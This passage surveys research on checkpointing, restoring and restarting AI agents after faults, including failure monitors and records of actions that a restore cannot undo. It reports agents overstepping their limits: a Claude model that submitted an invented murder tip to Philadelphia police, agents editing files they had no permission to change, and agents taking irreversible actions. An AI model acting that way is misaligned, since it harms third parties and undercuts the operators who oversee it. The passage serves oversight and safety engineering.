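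The runs were also much shorter than 1,000 steps, with a median gap of 5.5 steps. If the gap stayed that short in long runs, a checkpoint would fall inside it only about 9% of the time, so the latest checkpoint would usually be clean. But the median gap was 18 steps in the system whose typical run had 33 steps, and 5 steps in the system whose typical run had nine. This suggests that the gap grows with run length, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

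*Executable Prefix Values* provides better evidence that failures start early, because it measured the agent's chance of success instead of relying on someone's reading of the record. It resumed each failed run many times from different points and counted how often the agent still solved the task. In 47 failed runs of the main agent, the largest drop in success rate came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of them, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The agent had often just adopted a wrong diagnosis after reading a file, so a checkpoint saved just before the first edit could already contain the mistake.

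The origin can also be hard to find. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps without one decisive drop. Four AI judges tried to name the first mistake in each run, but the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen at about two thirds of the steps they named. An operator should therefore treat a judge's answer as a rough guide.

The practical rule is to keep several checkpoints spread over the whole run and return to one from before the suspected origin of the contamination. When the origin is uncertain, going back one checkpoint further is often better. If the operator restores a contaminated checkpoint in the running example, the next violation comes after about 20 steps. The operator can then go further back, so the mistake adds about one violation. Going back an extra 63 steps immediately adds only 0.063 expected violations, so it lowers the expected total if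 the newer checkpoint has more than about a 6% chance of being contaminated. The operator still has to repeat the work from those steps, and the estimate assumes that the detector catches the next violation.

### When a restore repeats the fault

Even a checkpoint from before the fault may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would make the same mistake. In the other four, the fault had also spread beyond the state that a local restore covers.

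In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or wrong description of the task. Restoring the team's earlier state also restores that description, so the operator has to correct it before the team continues. Likewise, if an impossible target or a missing rule led an agent to a violation, the operator has to fix the target or add the rule before the agent continues.

The 56 is probably too high an estimate of how many restores would fail. An AI annotator judged what would have happened without anyone rerunning the agents. If the problem was the agent's choice of plan, it may choose differently on the second attempt. A checkpoint also doesn't detect faults. When the annotator had to list controls that could both detect the fault and reach it, checkpointing qualified in only one run.

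### When to restart

An agent with a fixed number of steps should restart when a fresh attempt with the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than the current run. Restarting early leaves more steps for the new attempt but is more likely to discard a run that would have succeeded.

*Executable Prefix Values* measured this trade-off on coding tasks with a limit of 100 steps. The researchers used about 330 continuations per failed run to estimate the chance of success at different points in the run, then calculated how well different restart policies would perform. Without restarts, the main agent solved the affected tasks 44% of the time.

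| When the agent restarts | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| When a fresh attempt is first clearly better | +13 points |
| When success has become very unlikely | +9 points |
| When an AI judge sees the first mistake | −3 to −8 points |
| Always at step 10 | −7 points |

Some judges did badly because they reacted too late. On average, the step that OpenAI's o3 named came after 44 of the 100 steps, which left too little budget for another attempt. Other judges raised too many false alarms. The two newest found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting those runs would have thrown away work that was about to succeed. Lee's proposed restart at the three-quarter mark would also leave little room for a new attempt if the budget were fixed.

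The early restarts were also tested by running 240 fresh attempts with only the steps that remained. Of these, 39% succeeded, which is below the 45% the calculation had predicted but above the estimated 26% if the original runs had continued.

The 13-point gain is more of an upper limit than a forecast. No live monitor can run hundreds of continuations before each decision, and the calculation assumes that the policy never restarts a run that would have succeeded. The calculation also covers only tasks on which the agent had mixed results. The agent failed all eight attempts on 28 of the 150 tasks in the original sample, so another attempt at those tasks would probably fail too.

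### Keeping the edits but not the conversation

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can run while the agent works. (This team is separate from the one that annotated the 95 runs.) A small model reads the task and the agent's last eight steps and estimates whether the run will fail. After an alarm, a new run starts with a full budget and without the old conversation. The new agent can inspect the old code changes, which the prompt describes as unverified, and choose whether to apply them.

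The comparison used 500 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on 100 coding tasks. The monitor was set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. It stopped 194 runs, of which about 114 would have failed and about 80 would have succeeded. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| After an alarm | Failures turned into successes | Successes lost | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
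| Continue the run | 0 | 0 | 66.6% |
| Restart from scratch | 23 | 22 | 66.8% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% |

Restarting from scratch ruined slightly more runs than it rescued. When the new run had the old edits available, it could usually finish the job even after a false alarm. Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, because restarts with the edits used 43.8% more tokens than the original runs, while restarts from scratch used 18.2% more. Some of the extra tokens came from letting the interrupted run finish its current series of edits. When the system stopped the run immediately, the share of false alarms that ended in failure rose from 8.8% to 18.8%, probably because the new run received half-finished changes.

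Wang, Lyu and colleagues left out the conversation because they had noticed that written summaries tied the new run to the old run's faulty reasoning. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues on failed attempts left in the prompt.

After a violation, the old edits need a closer check. They may contain the violation, such as a change to a file the agent had no permission to change, and the new run may apply it without knowing about the rule. An operator can remove changes to protected files before giving the rest to the new run. The experiment measured whether the agent solved the task, not whether it followed rules.

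### Restoring files and context together

An agent can become confused if the files on disk differ from what its context describes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the files and context together at each step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt. The system then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

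The researchers tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without rewinding and 87.8% with it. Rewinding also raised the completion rate by 15.8 and 23.2 percentage points in two other harnesses. The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time.

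| What a rewind does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, adds a note | 87.8% |
| Restores files only, adds a note | 65.9% |
| Restores files and context, no note | 51.2% |
| Restores context only, adds a note | 43.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding, because the agent then had outdated information about its files. A context reset that starts a fresh agent on the current files can avoid this problem if the agent checks the files first. Restoring only the files kept the failed attempt in the context and lost most of the benefit. The earlier mistakes may have misled the agent, or its context may have described changes that no longer existed. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

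*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* leaves out written summaries, which seems to conflict with the note's large effect. The difference may be that the agent in AgentRewind's tests knew from feedback which requirement it had failed, so its note could contain reliable information. An agent without such feedback might pass on the belief that caused the problem.

In one example, the agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged image files. It first repaired a software library, then ran a program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the files. An agent that continued from there could not recreate the exact originals. One that always restarted from the beginning recovered the files but lost the repairs, and it failed 26 more times. The rewinding agent returned to the point just before it ran the program. This restored the files and kept the repairs, and the agent finished the assignment.

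Rewinding also did better when both methods started from the same failure. From 50 states in which GPT-5.4 had become stuck, continuing succeeded 8% of the time and rewinding 30%. However, the tests had no limit on steps or tokens, and deployed agents rarely get such precise feedback about what is wrong.

These systems can also miss violations, because they rely on the agent to decide when to rewind. AgentRewind rewinds only when the agent decides that it can't make progress. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a similar tool to use when its actions repeat without progress or rest on a wrong assumption. An agent that pays an invoice without the required signature may be making progress on its task and have no reason to rewind. In that case, a separate monitor has to trigger the restore and choose the checkpoint, because a contaminated agent may not recognise where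 it went wrong.

### Effects that outlast a restore

AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's workspace, but it can't recall an email or a payment. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because the agent can delete it. Sending an email or booking a ticket is only compensable, because a correction or cancellation limits the damage but doesn't restore the previous state. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

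One proposed rule is to return to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants. Under simple assumptions, this provably minimises the combined amount of lost work and compensation. The rule was designed for users who change their instructions during a job. After a violation, the operator may have to go back further, because the false belief behind the action can be much older than the action.

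In the running example, suppose one violation in five is irreversible. If the operator catches every violation immediately and restores a checkpoint, the chance that the job leaves lasting damage falls from 63.2% to about 18%, even under constant hazard. To bring it below 5%, no more than about one violation in twenty can be irreversible. An operator can work towards this by requiring approval only for irreversible actions, which is much easier than making every step twenty times as reliable.

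A form sent to the police shows why checkpoints can't replace such approval. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a Claude model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but didn't rule out submitting forms.

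CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Restoring the model to a checkpoint from before it filled in the form could not have withdrawn the tip, and would only have given the model a chance to send another. The notification was a compensating action, and it depended on a record of what the model had sent. Operators should therefore log outside actions in a place that a restore can't erase.

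A restored agent also needs this log to avoid repeating actions it has already taken. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare a second supplier. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier too.

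Ordinary software often prevents such repeats by giving each request a key and ignoring any request whose key has already been used. Wang and colleagues point out that this may fail with agents because the model writes the request again and may change its wording or contents, in which case a key based on the original text would not match.

Zheng and colleagues instead keep a record outside the agent's control. The record links each call to the real-world action it represents, so a second request to approve the same purchase reuses the first approval. Before allowing a restore, their program lists the ways the job could still finish within the rules. It rejects the restore if it can't keep every required result possible, and otherwise limits the agent to the safe ways of continuing. A computer-checked proof covers the core of the method.

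The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through this program and someone has described the possible calls before the restore takes effect. That is realistic for purchasing, but much harder for an agent that can browse any website. For such an agent, a simpler precaution is to hold outgoing messages, forms and payments until someone has checked the steps that led to them. Until then, the operator can still cancel them.
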